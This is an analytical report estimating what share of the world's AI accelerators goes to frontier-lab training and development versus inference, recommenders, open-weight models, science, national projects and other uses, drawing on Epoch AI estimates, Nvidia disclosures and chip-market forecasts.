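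Kress talked about inference on the 2026 calls but gave no new percentage in her prepared remarks in February, May or August. In February, she said on NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that demand was strengthening as customers installed more hardware for inference "in addition to training". In May, she credited record growth partly to an "inflection in inference demand" on NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). In August, Huang said that a person's use of an AI agent probably takes 15 to 100 times as much computing as direct use of a model. These remarks suggest that inference is growing quickly, but training could be growing just as quickly.

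The executives now emphasize that customers can use the same hardware for training and inference. Huang told analysts in August that Nvidia's racks form "one fungible system" for every phase from preparing data to inference. Nvidia has a reason to stress this, since interchangeable chips are less risky to buy and finance, but Google and many other chip owners also use the same hardware for both. If the chips are as interchangeable as Huang says, Nvidia will find it harder to estimate the division between training and inference from its sales.

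The percentages Kress did give in 2026 are about customers and types of work. In February she expected roughly half of Nvidia's long-term opportunity to come from moving existing data-center work to GPUs and from hyperscalers' use of AI in services such as search, advertising and recommendations. In August she said that the AI labs Nvidia expects to support with its own balance sheet would contribute about a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. That quarter includes both training and inference, and it excludes any labs that can pay without Nvidia's help. It may help estimate how many chips the labs will receive, but it can't replace the 40% figure.

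### Estimates for the whole market

Consultancies have published more recent splits, but these cover a narrower market. Futurum (2026), a technology research firm, estimates that training accounts for 41.4% of infrastructure spending on AI platforms, or $16.3 billion, down from 73.9% in 2022. It estimates that spending on inference matched spending on training in 2024 and exceeded it in 2025. It projects that training's share will fall to 28.3% by 2030.

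Futurum's amounts are too small to cover all AI computing. If the $16.3 billion for training is 41.4% of the total, the total is about $39 billion, or a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue in fiscal 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent about $12 billion on development compute in 2025, if half of the roughly $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly paid for cloud computing went to development. That would leave only about $4 billion for training by everyone else, including Google and Meta, so Futurum's category must exclude much of the computing that large companies do for themselves. Futurum also projects that spending on training will rise to $42.2 billion by 2030, 2.6 times the current amount, even as its share of the total falls.

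One could instead try to estimate inference from the number of tokens that the world's models process. Epoch AI calculates that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could write 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 if requests were short. With prompts of 128,000 tokens they could write only 500 million. Exponential View, a research publication, estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second, most of which are probably tokens that models read rather than write. At eight tokens read for every one written, the models write about 560 million per second:

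5 billion ÷ 9 ≈ 560 million

560 million ÷ 20 billion ≈ 3%

The world's inference would then need only about 3% of those chips, or around 220,000 H100e. Using the long prompts instead raises this to about 8%, or 620,000 H100e. OpenAI alone used about half of its 1.7 million H100e to serve users, so both results are far too low. OpenAI's models may be larger than Kimi K2.6, and the calculation assumes that racks are full all day, whereas labs need spare capacity for busy hours. Token counts therefore can't yet show how much of the world's hardware is running inference.

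Token counts give some evidence of how the split is changing. The number of tokens that providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. If both trends continued, providers would have to give inference a larger share of their chips, raise prices or move users to smaller models. Anthropic's accounts are a reason not to assume that they will give inference a larger share.

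Press reports also say that Epoch AI projects training will stay at about 5% of AI compute. It is unclear which Epoch AI publication this figure comes from or what it counts, but the figure is too low to cover all development compute. If OpenAI used half of its capacity for development at the end of 2025 and Anthropic used 60%, the two labs together used about 1.6 million H100e for development, or 10% of the roughly 16 million then running worldwide.

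The 5% does fit final training runs as a share of a single lab's computing. If half of a lab's capacity goes to development, as at OpenAI in 2025, and final runs take 9.6% of that, as at OpenAI in 2024, the result is:

50% × 9.6% ≈ 5%

That match could be a coincidence. But quoting 5% as the share of the world's chips that goes to making frontier models leaves out the experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models that made up about nine-tenths of OpenAI's development spending.

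## What are the other accelerators used for?

Accelerators outside the five frontier labs run advertising systems, open-weight language models, scientific simulations, self-driving research and national AI projects, but the share that goes to each is mostly unknown. Epoch AI names likely uses without attempting a full breakdown, and no other public source gives one. Companies publish figures for a few uses in dollars, tokens or chips, but they overlap too much to add together.

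### What subtraction leaves

The five labs used about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's models of Google and Meta also imply how much computing power those two companies used for their own products outside their labs. The figure for all other uses is what remains after subtracting these amounts from the total.

| Use, December 2025 | Million H100e | Share | Basis |
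|---|---|---|---|
| Five frontier labs | 6.13 | 38% | Power, spending and chip counts, with guesses for two labs |
| Meta outside its AI lab | 0.83 | 5% | Meta's running chips minus a guess at the lab's share |
| Google's own products outside DeepMind | 0.74 | 5% | Google's internal half minus a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Everything else | 8.30 | 52% | Remainder |

The second and third rows could together total from about 0.65 million to 2.2 million H100e, depending on where the labs' shares fall within Epoch AI's ranges. The Meta row leaves out MTIA, Meta's in-house chip, which it had in fairly small numbers in 2025. "Everything else" includes the chips used by the customers of every cloud company, by all Chinese users, and by Microsoft to run OpenAI's models, so part of it is still frontier inference.

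The companies that own the accelerators have better data on how they are used. According to *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025), Google's engineers can break down the company's internal TPU fleet by type of model and by whether the chips are used for training or serving.

### Recommender and advertising systems

A recommender predicts how likely a person is to click on, watch or buy each item, so that an app can show the most promising ones. Most of its inputs are categories, such as a word in a search or a video the person has watched. The model looks up each category in an embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every possible value. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a table with 80,000 words and 100 numbers for each. Neural-network layers then combine the rows into a prediction.

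A lookup takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory. The tables of one Google model can fill several terabytes, so Google spreads them over many chips, which must exchange data constantly. Large recommenders therefore benefit from the fast memory and fast connections of high-end accelerators. Google's advertising models learn from more than a trillion examples and handle well over 100,000 requests per second.

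Jouppi and colleagues also published a rare measured breakdown of how Google used its TPU v4 chips for training, covering 30 days in October 2022. Recommenders and similar networks accounted for 24% of the chips used, large language models for 31%, and BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, for 26%. These figures cover only one company's training on one type of chip, in the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can't infer recommenders' share today from them.

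Recommenders can use the newest hardware, as Meta's main advertising model, GEM, does. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports a training cluster of several thousand of the latest GPUs, and PyTorch's *Generalized Dot-Product Attention* describes tests of code for GEM on Nvidia B200s in Meta's clusters. Over 12 months, Meta quadrupled the operations it used to train GEM, but it needed only about twice as much chip capacity because it also doubled the fraction of peak speed it achieved, to between 20% and 25%.

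Meta (2025) called GEM the industry's largest foundation model for recommendations, yet its training takes up little of Meta's hardware. If the "several thousand" GPUs in GEM's training cluster means 5,000, at about 2.5 H100e each, the cluster has 12,500 H100e, or 1.5% of the 0.83 million in the table. Experiments, other models and inference presumably account for most of the rest. The inference load is large because an advertising system has to rank thousands of ads within milliseconds and process millions of candidates per second (Meta, *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws*, 2026).

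Some recommenders need much less hardware. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025) covers five models that made up more than half of one Google system's production work. The training system had 128 TPU v4 chips, 1/32 of a full TPU v4 supercomputer. Google had been using TPU v4 since 2020.

### Open-weight models

Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, so cloud providers and ordinary companies can serve one without involving its developer. They use accelerators for this mainly to run inference, though some companies also train a model further to adapt it to their own data.

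The best evidence of scale comes from the companies that serve these models. Fireworks, one of the largest, announced in November 2026 that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, or about 460 million per second, on models that customers had customized (Lambert, 2026, *How big is the open model economy today?*). The token-based method that gave 220,000 H100e for all inference worldwide would give about 20,000 H100e for this traffic, but that estimate is probably several times too low.

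Lambert expects Fireworks' total to be well above 100 trillion tokens a day, but calls all measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise". Amazon and Microsoft probably serve a lot of open models too, but he has not seen either company report that use separately.

Gateways, which pass developers' requests on to many models, publish more detailed data. Open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026 (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026). On OpenRouter, another gateway, eight of the ten most-used models that month were open-weight, seven of them from Chinese developers (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). But this traffic excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so these figures probably overstate open models' share of all use. A share of tokens also isn't a share of computation, because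 small models use far less computation per token than large ones.

The hardware these models need varies just as much. Mozilla found that, on a general test of ability, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below. *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents* (Cai, Frye and colleagues, 2026) argues that models good enough for coding agents have trillions of weights and must run close to the chips' peak speed. The authors work for Modal, which sells such computing, but a trillion weights do take up too much memory for most older and smaller machines.

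### Smaller and Chinese developers

Many companies outside the five labs train their own models. In a May 2026 letter to shareholders, Jensen Huang listed Cursor, Perplexity, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection and Skild among Nvidia's newer customers (NVIDIA, 2026). Their work includes training and inference, and those that train large models have the same reasons as a frontier lab to want the newest chips.

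Two Chinese developers have disclosed enough to show the scale of a smaller competitor. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $357 million on development compute in a year. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for:

357 million ÷ 2 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 20,000 chips running all year

OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was more than 80 times as large. Other Chinese developers may have far more chips than MiniMax or Z.ai.

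Whether this training counts as frontier training depends partly on how "frontier" is defined. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models can handle coding tasks of a given length about four months after closed models can. Someone who objects to training frontier models because of their capabilities would have much the same objection to training a model that reaches those capabilities four months later.

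### Images, audio and video

Epoch AI lists audio and visual generation among the likely uses of the remainder. The labs' own totals include some of this work too.

Denain and Wu estimate that training MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 cost $5 million to $51 million, enough to pay for 1,000 to 10,000 chips for about 15 weeks at $2 per chip-hour. They assumed that MiniMax used H800s, which are a generation behind Blackwell, so a company can probably train a competitive video model without the latest hardware. Popular video products also need accelerators for inference.

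Other image and audio models are tiny by comparison. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone, so inference needs no data-center accelerator.

### Science and biology

Scientists use accelerators in supercomputers to simulate physical systems such as the climate or the movement of molecules, which is neither training nor inference. They also train models on these machines and use the models to predict the weather or search for drugs.

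The US Department of Energy's planned machine with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs is the largest example with a known chip count. At about 2.5 H100e per GPU, it would have 250,000 H100e, roughly a fifth of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. In August 2026 NVIDIA counted a record 35 new supercomputers with its chips in development across Europe, but the number of machines is a poor guide to their combined size. These projects buy current chips because they are building new machines, though much of the science could run more slowly on older chips.

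Nvidia offers a family of models for biology and chemistry called BioNeMo, and the pharmaceutical company Lilly is building specialized AI systems on Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia often features drug discovery in its publicity, perhaps because it seems the easiest use to defend.

### Driving and robotics

NVIDIA reported $6 billion of revenue in fiscal 2026 from "physical AI", its term for robots, self-driving vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. That was under 3% of its total revenue. Automotive revenue was $2.3 billion, and the two figures probably overlap.

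Developers train a driving or robot model in a data center, refine it in simulation, and then install it in the vehicle or robot. The first two steps can benefit from top-end accelerators. Once installed, the model runs inference on a smaller chip inside the machine, and Nvidia reports sales of these chips under Edge Computing. A million robotaxis could therefore contain many Nvidia chips without using much of the output of top-end accelerators. Alphabet's self-driving work also uses part of Google's internal capacity, but Epoch AI's estimates do not separate that part from search, maps and advertising.

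### Governments and national projects

Nvidia's revenue from "sovereign AI", computing capacity that countries build for themselves, was more than $30 billion in fiscal 2026, over three times the previous year's amount. If all of it was data-center revenue, sovereign AI made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-center total and was the largest use outside the labs for which Nvidia has published a dollar figure.

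The projects are getting larger. In August 2026 NVIDIA announced partnerships with SK Telecom, Naver and Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in South Korea "at gigawatt scale". One gigawatt of GB200s would provide about 1.2 million H100e, as much as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. South Korea does not have that capacity yet, and the companies may take years to build it.

However, "sovereign" describes who controls the hardware, not how it is used. A government may use it to train a model in the national language, as a Swiss public consortium did on public supercomputers, or to run inference for hospitals and tax offices. It may also rent capacity to businesses or use it for military research. National projects overlap with the scientific supercomputers, so adding the two would count some machines twice.

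### Uses that may do harm

Military work can use the same hardware as any other AI project. Huang's letter in Nvidia's annual review describes a partnership with Dell and Palantir, a software company with large defense contracts, to install AI systems that are cut off from outside networks and can be set up in "any country, region, or field environment". Hospitals, power companies and armies might all want such a system. Nvidia's revenue categories do not separate military buyers from civilian ones. Even a buyer's name may not reveal the purpose, since Chinese universities with military ties have acquired A100 servers.

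Even a complete breakdown of accelerator use by type of model would not show how much goes to surveillance. Convolutional networks, which are common in image analysis, accounted for 12% of Google's TPU v4 training in October 2022. Such a network can look for tumors in a scan or recognize faces in a crowd, and both uses would appear in the same row of the table. Separating them would require information about the customer and the data.

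Fraud may not show up in chip statistics at all, because it can do a lot of damage with very little hardware. On Epoch AI's figures for short requests to Kimi K2.6, one rack of 72 Blackwell chips can write about 455,000 tokens per second. If a scam message takes 500 tokens, the rack could write:

455,000 ÷ 500 × 86,400 ≈ 79 million messages a day

That rack is about 0.001% of the world's running AI computing power. A fraudster doesn't need to own it, because they could send requests to a cloud company or a frontier lab, where the requests would count as ordinary inference. So computing power is a poor measure of this kind of harm.

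People also disagree about some of the largest legal uses. Meta's recommenders are very effective at increasing the time people spend on its apps, which advertisers value and many critics of social media consider harmful.

Accelerators that are not used for frontier training may still have uses that are not benign, such as weapons research, surveillance and fraud. For someone who objects to frontier training, subtracting its share from 100% therefore gives an upper limit on the benign share. How much these other uses lower the benign share cannot be determined from sales and capacity figures.

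## How much of the output goes to frontier training?

At the end of 2025, frontier labs were using roughly 19% of the world's running AI computing power to develop models, and final training runs took about 2%. Among the chips that came into use during the year, the share for development was about 22%. These are central estimates, and the true share for development could plausibly be between 15% and 30%.

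### The share of the installed stock

The estimate multiplies the labs' share of running accelerators by the part of their computing that goes to development, and then by the part of development that goes to final runs:

38% × 50% × 9.6% ≈ 1.8%

Leaving out the last factor gives the 19% for all development. These results are this report's calculations, not Epoch AI's. They combine Epoch AI's estimate of the labs' capacity and its reading of OpenAI's spending in 2025 with Denain and Wu's ratio for OpenAI in 2024. The table gives results for the three world totals that Epoch AI considers, and for the higher ratio at MiniMax, where final runs took 22.6% of development spending.

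| Share of the world total, end of 2025 | 20 million H100e (all sold) | 16 million (one-quarter delay) | 12 million (two-quarter delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the five labs do | 31% | 38% | 51% |
| Development, at half of the labs' use | 15% | 19% | 26% |
| Final runs, at OpenAI's ratio | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Final runs, at MiniMax's ratio | 3.5% | 4.3% | 5.8% |

The outer columns exaggerate the uncertainty. If the labs and the world have the same two-quarter installation delay, the labs' share is 47%. With no delay it is 36%, because all of Google's and Meta's chips would have been running and the five labs would have had about 7.1 million of the 20 million H100e. With equal delays, development takes between 18% and 24%.

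The weakest assumption is that OpenAI's ratios hold at all five labs. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between development and serving users in 2025, but the other labs seem to have used a larger share for development. Anthropic spent 60% of its 2025 computing bill on training. Epoch AI treats Alphabet's accounts as weak evidence that DeepMind had around 1 million H100e for research and development, which would be 63% of DeepMind's estimated total. Epoch AI also thinks xAI probably spent less on inference than on development in 2024.

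There is no comparable evidence for Meta's lab. If Meta's lab and SpaceXAI each used 80% of their chips for development, the five labs' development compute, in millions of H100e, would be:

0.87 (OpenAI) + 1.00 (DeepMind) + 0.71 (Anthropic) + 0.80 (Meta) + 0.49 (SpaceXAI) = 3.87

That is 24% of the 16 million. The 80% is a guess, but the total would fall back to 19% only if the figure were much lower at both labs. So half is more likely too low than too high.

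The 9.6% ratio for final runs dates from 2024 and may well be too high for 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI's flagship model of 2025 had a smaller final run than its predecessor, while the company's spending on development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion. One reason to spend so much on experiments is that a lab wants to be sure its methods work before it commits to a long and costly run, as Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

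If labs reserve their newest and most expensive clusters for final runs, those runs' share of chips could also differ somewhat from their share of spending.

### A check from the size of training runs

The sizes of known training runs provide a separate check on the 2%, since they do not depend on how labs classify their spending. Using the H100's 16-bit speed and a utilization of 30%, 16 million H100e could perform this many operations in a year:

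16 million × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁹

Epoch AI's September 2026 summary of its findings listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 0.3% of the total. The labs would have had to complete five or six runs of that size in a year to reach 1.8%.

However, fewer than 16 million H100e were running for most of the year. If the running stock tripled at a steady rate during 2025, from about 5.3 million to 16 million, it averaged 9.7 million. Training Grok 4 would then have used about 0.55% of the year's possible operations, and between three and four runs of that size would have used 1.8%. Five labs that each trained several models, most of them smaller than Grok 4, could have used roughly that much. To reach 10%, they would have needed 18 runs the size of Grok 4's, the largest known.

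OpenAI has since trained a model on a bigger cluster. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. The article at one point describes them as 100,000 server racks, which can't be right because, at 72 GPUs per rack, they would come to about 18 million H100e, more than the whole world had running at the end of 2025.

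OpenAI has not published the number of operations. If the chips were GB200s, each with about 2.5 times the speed of an H100, one day of training would have involved:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Three months at that rate would give about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than Grok 4 took to train, and six months would give 1.2 × 10²⁷. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could double either figure. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal analysis on the forum LessWrong, Nesov estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026 and guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 is one of them.

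If the world's running stock of computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, it reached about 26 million H100e by mid-2026, enough for 2.4 × 10²⁹ operations a year. Astra's training run would use 0.2% to 0.5% of that, and training a model of the size Nesov suggests would take just over 0.5%.

Comparing chip counts is simpler still, because it doesn't require knowing how long the run lasted. Astra's 100,000 GPUs amount to about 253,000 H100e. During the run, they made up about 1% of the world's AI computing power in operation, and less than 15% of OpenAI's if the company's fleet kept growing after December 2025.

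These comparisons support a figure of one or two percent for final training runs. They can't test the 19% figure for development because labs rarely publish how many operations their experiments use.

### The share of a year's output

Epoch AI has estimated each lab's capacity at the end of 2024 and at the end of 2025, and the difference is what each lab added during 2025. Amounts are in millions of H100e. The last column uses Epoch AI's finding that cumulative sales tripled to 20 million during 2025, which means about 13.3 million were sold that year.

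| Lab | December 2024 | December 2025 | Added in 2025 | Share of 2025 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.36 | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.16 | 9% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.98 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 3% |
| Five labs | 1.46 | 6.13 | 4.66 | 35% |

The 35% is too low as an estimate of the labs' share of output, because it divides chips that were running by chips that companies had sold. With a delay of one quarter, and a running stock that tripled over the year, about 10.7 million H100e started running in 2025:

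4.66 ÷ 10.7 ≈ 44%

A delay of two quarters reduces that 10.7 million to about 8 million. It also lowers the labs' additions to about 4.4 million, because fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would have been running in either year. The labs' share of new chips would then rise to 55%, even though they still had less than half of the stock.

If development took half of the computing capacity the labs added, it took about 22% of all new capacity (range 17% to 27%). Final training runs took about 2%. Half may be slightly high for OpenAI, where computing for serving users grew faster than computing for development. OpenAI put about 65% of its computing into development in 2024 (250,000 H100e) and half in 2025 (870,000 H100e). The increase of 620,000 is 46% of the chips it added. Applying 46% to all five labs would lower development's share of output from 22% to 20%.

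The 2024 figures are rough, especially for DeepMind, whose range runs from 214,000 to 775,000 H100e. But the labs were much smaller then, so the errors have little effect. If DeepMind and Meta's lab had both been at the top of their ranges in 2024, the five labs would have taken 38% of new capacity instead of 44%.

The labs' share of Nvidia's chips, measured by computing power, is probably close to their share of all accelerators worldwide. Nvidia chips made up a little over 60% of the world total, or nearly 10 million of the 16 million H100e. OpenAI and SpaceXAI mostly use Nvidia chips, which also make up about four-fifths of Meta's accelerators and a quarter of Google's. If Meta's lab and DeepMind have the same mix as their parent companies, the four labs used about 3.5 million H100e of Nvidia chips, or 36% of the Nvidia total. Anthropic's GPUs could raise that to at most about 43%. The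 labs' share of Nvidia's revenue may be different.

### Where the share is heading

The labs' share of the running stock rose from about 27% at the end of 2024 to 38% a year later. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

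Spending has probably grown faster than capacity, because newer contracts can be far more expensive. For the 280,000 H100e or so that it is renting from SpaceX, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month, according to Epoch AI:

$920 million × 12 ÷ (280,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $4.50 per H100e-hour

Epoch AI puts the price of long contracts signed in mid-2025 at $1.30 to $1.60. A lab paying the price Google agreed to would have to triple its spending to rent the same number of chips. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity comes from other suppliers, so their average prices may not have risen that much.

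Estimates based on electrical power leave it unclear whether the two labs' share grew in 2026. Forecasts give each lab 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, but Nesov argues that these figures include the chips cloud companies use to serve the labs' models, and puts each lab's own capacity at 3 to 4 gigawatts. At 1,200 H100e per megawatt, about what Nvidia's GB200 provides, the two labs together would have about 8.4 million H100e on Nesov's estimate and 13.2 million on the higher forecasts. If the world's running capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach about 42 million H100e. The two labs' share would then be 20% or 31%, compared with 18% at the end of 2025. Older chips in the labs' fleets would lower both percentages.

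Small differences in growth matter a great deal over several years. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which two labs start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year and reaches roughly 80% after five years:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 84%

If the labs' computing capacity tripled each year while the world total grew 2.6-fold, their share would reach about 41% after five years. If their capacity quadrupled each year instead, their share would pass 80% in a little over three years. World growth closer to 2.6-fold a year now looks more realistic than a tripling, since Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

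AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects less concentration. It puts the world stock at 100 million H100e by December 2027, with the largest two or three AI companies holding 15% to 20%. If each holds that share, two would have 30% to 40% of the stock and three would have 45% to 60%. At recent growth rates, total sales would pass 100 million H100e before that date.

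The labs' compute can grow faster than the world's only while they can take chips from other users. This may be difficult because cloud companies have already committed much of their capacity under long contracts, and recommender systems earn enough for Google and Meta to keep investing in them. Demand for open-weight models may also be growing quickly. Once the labs have taken most of the available chips, their growth depends on total production. Epoch AI calculates that for the labs to keep quadrupling their compute each year after that, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

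The labs also need revenue to pay for the chips. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). They note that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely more than double it in a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both growing far faster than that. Such growth would be hard to sustain for five years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the largest labs are planning projects that cost far more than their profits.

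Final runs could remain a small part of the labs' share even if that share rises sharply. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, nearly twice as fast as the world's AI computing capacity. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of world capacity would roughly double every year. But a fivefold increase on Grok 4 would have meant a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026, about twice the higher estimate for Astra in 16-bit arithmetic.

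OpenAI's next cluster may be about four times as large as Astra's, since PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. If these GPUs are also GB200s, they would equal about 1 million H100e, or 1.5% of the stock running in mid-2027 at recent growth rates. Nesov expects the largest models of 2028 to take about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, which would be roughly 1.2% of what the world's chips could perform that year.

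### Which uncertainties matter most

The answer depends far more on how "frontier training" is defined than on any measurement. The next table starts from the central estimate of 19% for the stock and changes one input at a time, ordered by size of effect.

| Uncertainty | Values tried | Resulting share of the running stock |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "frontier training" | Final runs only, or everything the labs do | 2% to 38% |
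| Labs' division between development and serving | 40% to 70% for development | 15% to 27% |
| World total | 20% higher or lower | 16% to 24% |
| Frontier developers outside the five labs | Up to 2 million H100e | 19% to 25% |
| DeepMind's and Meta's shares of their parents' chips | Both low or both high | 17% to 23% |
| Installation delay, applied to everyone | None to two quarters | 18% to 24% |
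| OpenAI's capacity | Epoch AI's 90% interval | 18% to 21% |

Three of these rows have nearly the same effect, so their order means little. The 20% error in the world total is a guess. Epoch AI gives most of its sales estimates a range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, but errors for different chips should partly cancel out. An error in the world total would also change the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab, which start from the same sales data, so its effect is probably smaller than the table suggests.

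For final runs alone, using MiniMax's ratio of final-run to development spending instead of OpenAI's raises the share from 1.8% to 4.3%. Only changing the definition of frontier training has a larger effect.

Several errors could also point in the same direction. Suppose that installation took two quarters, that developers outside the five labs had 2 million H100e, and that all of them used 70% of their chips for development. Development's share would then be:

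(5.6 + 2) ÷ 12 × 70% ≈ 44%

Even with this combination, development accounts for less than half of the running stock. All uses of chips by the same developers, including serving customers, would account for 63%.

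## Does "mostly benign uses" describe top-end accelerators or only the wider chip market?

Most semiconductors and most GPUs have nothing to do with frontier training, so "mostly benign uses" fits both markets. It also fits data-center accelerators if "frontier training" means only final training runs, or even all development work. If the term covers everything the frontier labs do, the description is false for the largest clusters, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether it is true of the newest chips.

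### What Nvidia has claimed, and about which chips

In January 2025 the American government announced the AI Diffusion rule, which would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, objected in a statement that companies, start-ups and universities were using "mainstream AI" in healthcare, agriculture, manufacturing and education. He also argued that gaming PCs already contain the controlled technology, which extended his defense from AI chips to GPUs in general.

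In a regulatory filing of January 13, Nvidia instead told investors that the rule would affect the B200 and GB200, then its latest data-center chips, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s SEC Filing Highlights U.S. AI Diffusion Rule’s Impact on B200, GB200* (2025). How people use gaming cards is weak evidence of how those two products are used.

Finkle had a point about the technology, since Nvidia's gaming and data-center chips use related designs. Tom's Hardware's *US AI Diffusion Policy may harm Nvidia's sales* (2025) reported that virtually all Nvidia GPUs would fall under the rule, although its headline referred only to AI GPUs. But rules can separate the two kinds of product. American export rules from October 2023 exempt chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centers, unless the chips exceed a high performance threshold. Nvidia's license for its GeForce driver software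 has barred most data-center use since the end of 2017. Many advocates of controls also want to leave consumer products alone. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, for example, recommended in 2024 that rules on computing power exclude small-scale and non-AI computing.

Jensen Huang came closer to a claim about data-center accelerators on the May 2026 earnings call. Explaining Nvidia's new revenue categories, he told analysts that "AI is very diverse" and mentioned proteins, chemicals, physics, industrial robots, energy companies and supercomputing centers (NVIDIA). He was describing the variety of uses, and one use could still take most of the computing. Neither Huang nor Finkle gave a percentage, so the "mostly" in the claim still needs testing.

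### All semiconductors

AI chips are a tiny fraction of the chips that people buy. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* puts annual sales at about 1.05 trillion chips, of which fewer than 20 million are for generative AI. Deloitte calls this roughly 0.2% of the total, but its own counts give a share a hundred times smaller:

20 million ÷ 1.05 trillion ≈ 0.002%

That is about one chip in 50,000. Even 20 million may be too high. It rests on an estimate that the leading manufacturer, presumably Nvidia, will make about 16 million AI chips in 2026, or 4 million a quarter. At that rate, Nvidia's $60 billion in revenue from data-center computing hardware in the quarter to April would be only $15,000 per chip.

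AI chips make up far more of the industry's revenue. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, estimates that AI processors brought in more than $200 billion in 2025, about a quarter of all chip sales. Deloitte expected generative-AI chips to bring in about $500 billion in 2026, about half of the $975 billion forecast for all chips.

Forecasts of total chip sales in 2026 have since risen so much that Deloitte's $500 billion would now be 28% of the total, no longer close to half. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, now expects sales of $1.8 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Memory prices explain much of the increase. In August Gartner forecast that memory revenue would nearly quadruple in 2026 and make up 54% of the market.

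Gartner also put AI data centers' share at 36.5%, including their memory, networking chips and ordinary processors. IDC's *Semiconductor Market to Surge Past the Trillion-Dollar Threshold* (2026) gives a similar share for data-center chips of every kind, 37% or $477 billion, compared with $90 billion for chips in mobile devices.

Frontier labs took about 44% of the accelerator capacity that came into use in 2025. If they accounted for the same share of spending on AI data-center chips, everything they do would take about a sixth of the whole chip market:

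36.5% × 44% ≈ 16%

Gartner expects AI data centers to account for 53% of chip revenue by 2030. Even then, the labs would have to use about 94% of that hardware to make up half of the market. "Mostly benign uses" is accurate for semiconductors as a whole, however frontier training is defined, and is likely to stay accurate for years.

### GPUs and data-center accelerators

Accelerators' share of the GPU market depends on whether one counts units or money. Companies shipped 75.5 million graphics processors for PCs in the second quarter of 2026 (Peddie, *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y*, 2026). Deloitte's upper limit of 20 million AI chips a year is 5 million a quarter, so accelerators would be at most about 6% of the combined total.

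Most of those 75.5 million are graphics circuits built into ordinary processors. Separate graphics cards, the kind gamers buy, are far fewer. *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports 11.2 million in the third quarter, which implies about 12.4 million in the second. Against those cards alone, accelerators could be as much as 29% of units. That share is probably rising, because data-center board shipments grew 29% in the third quarter while graphics card shipments fell.

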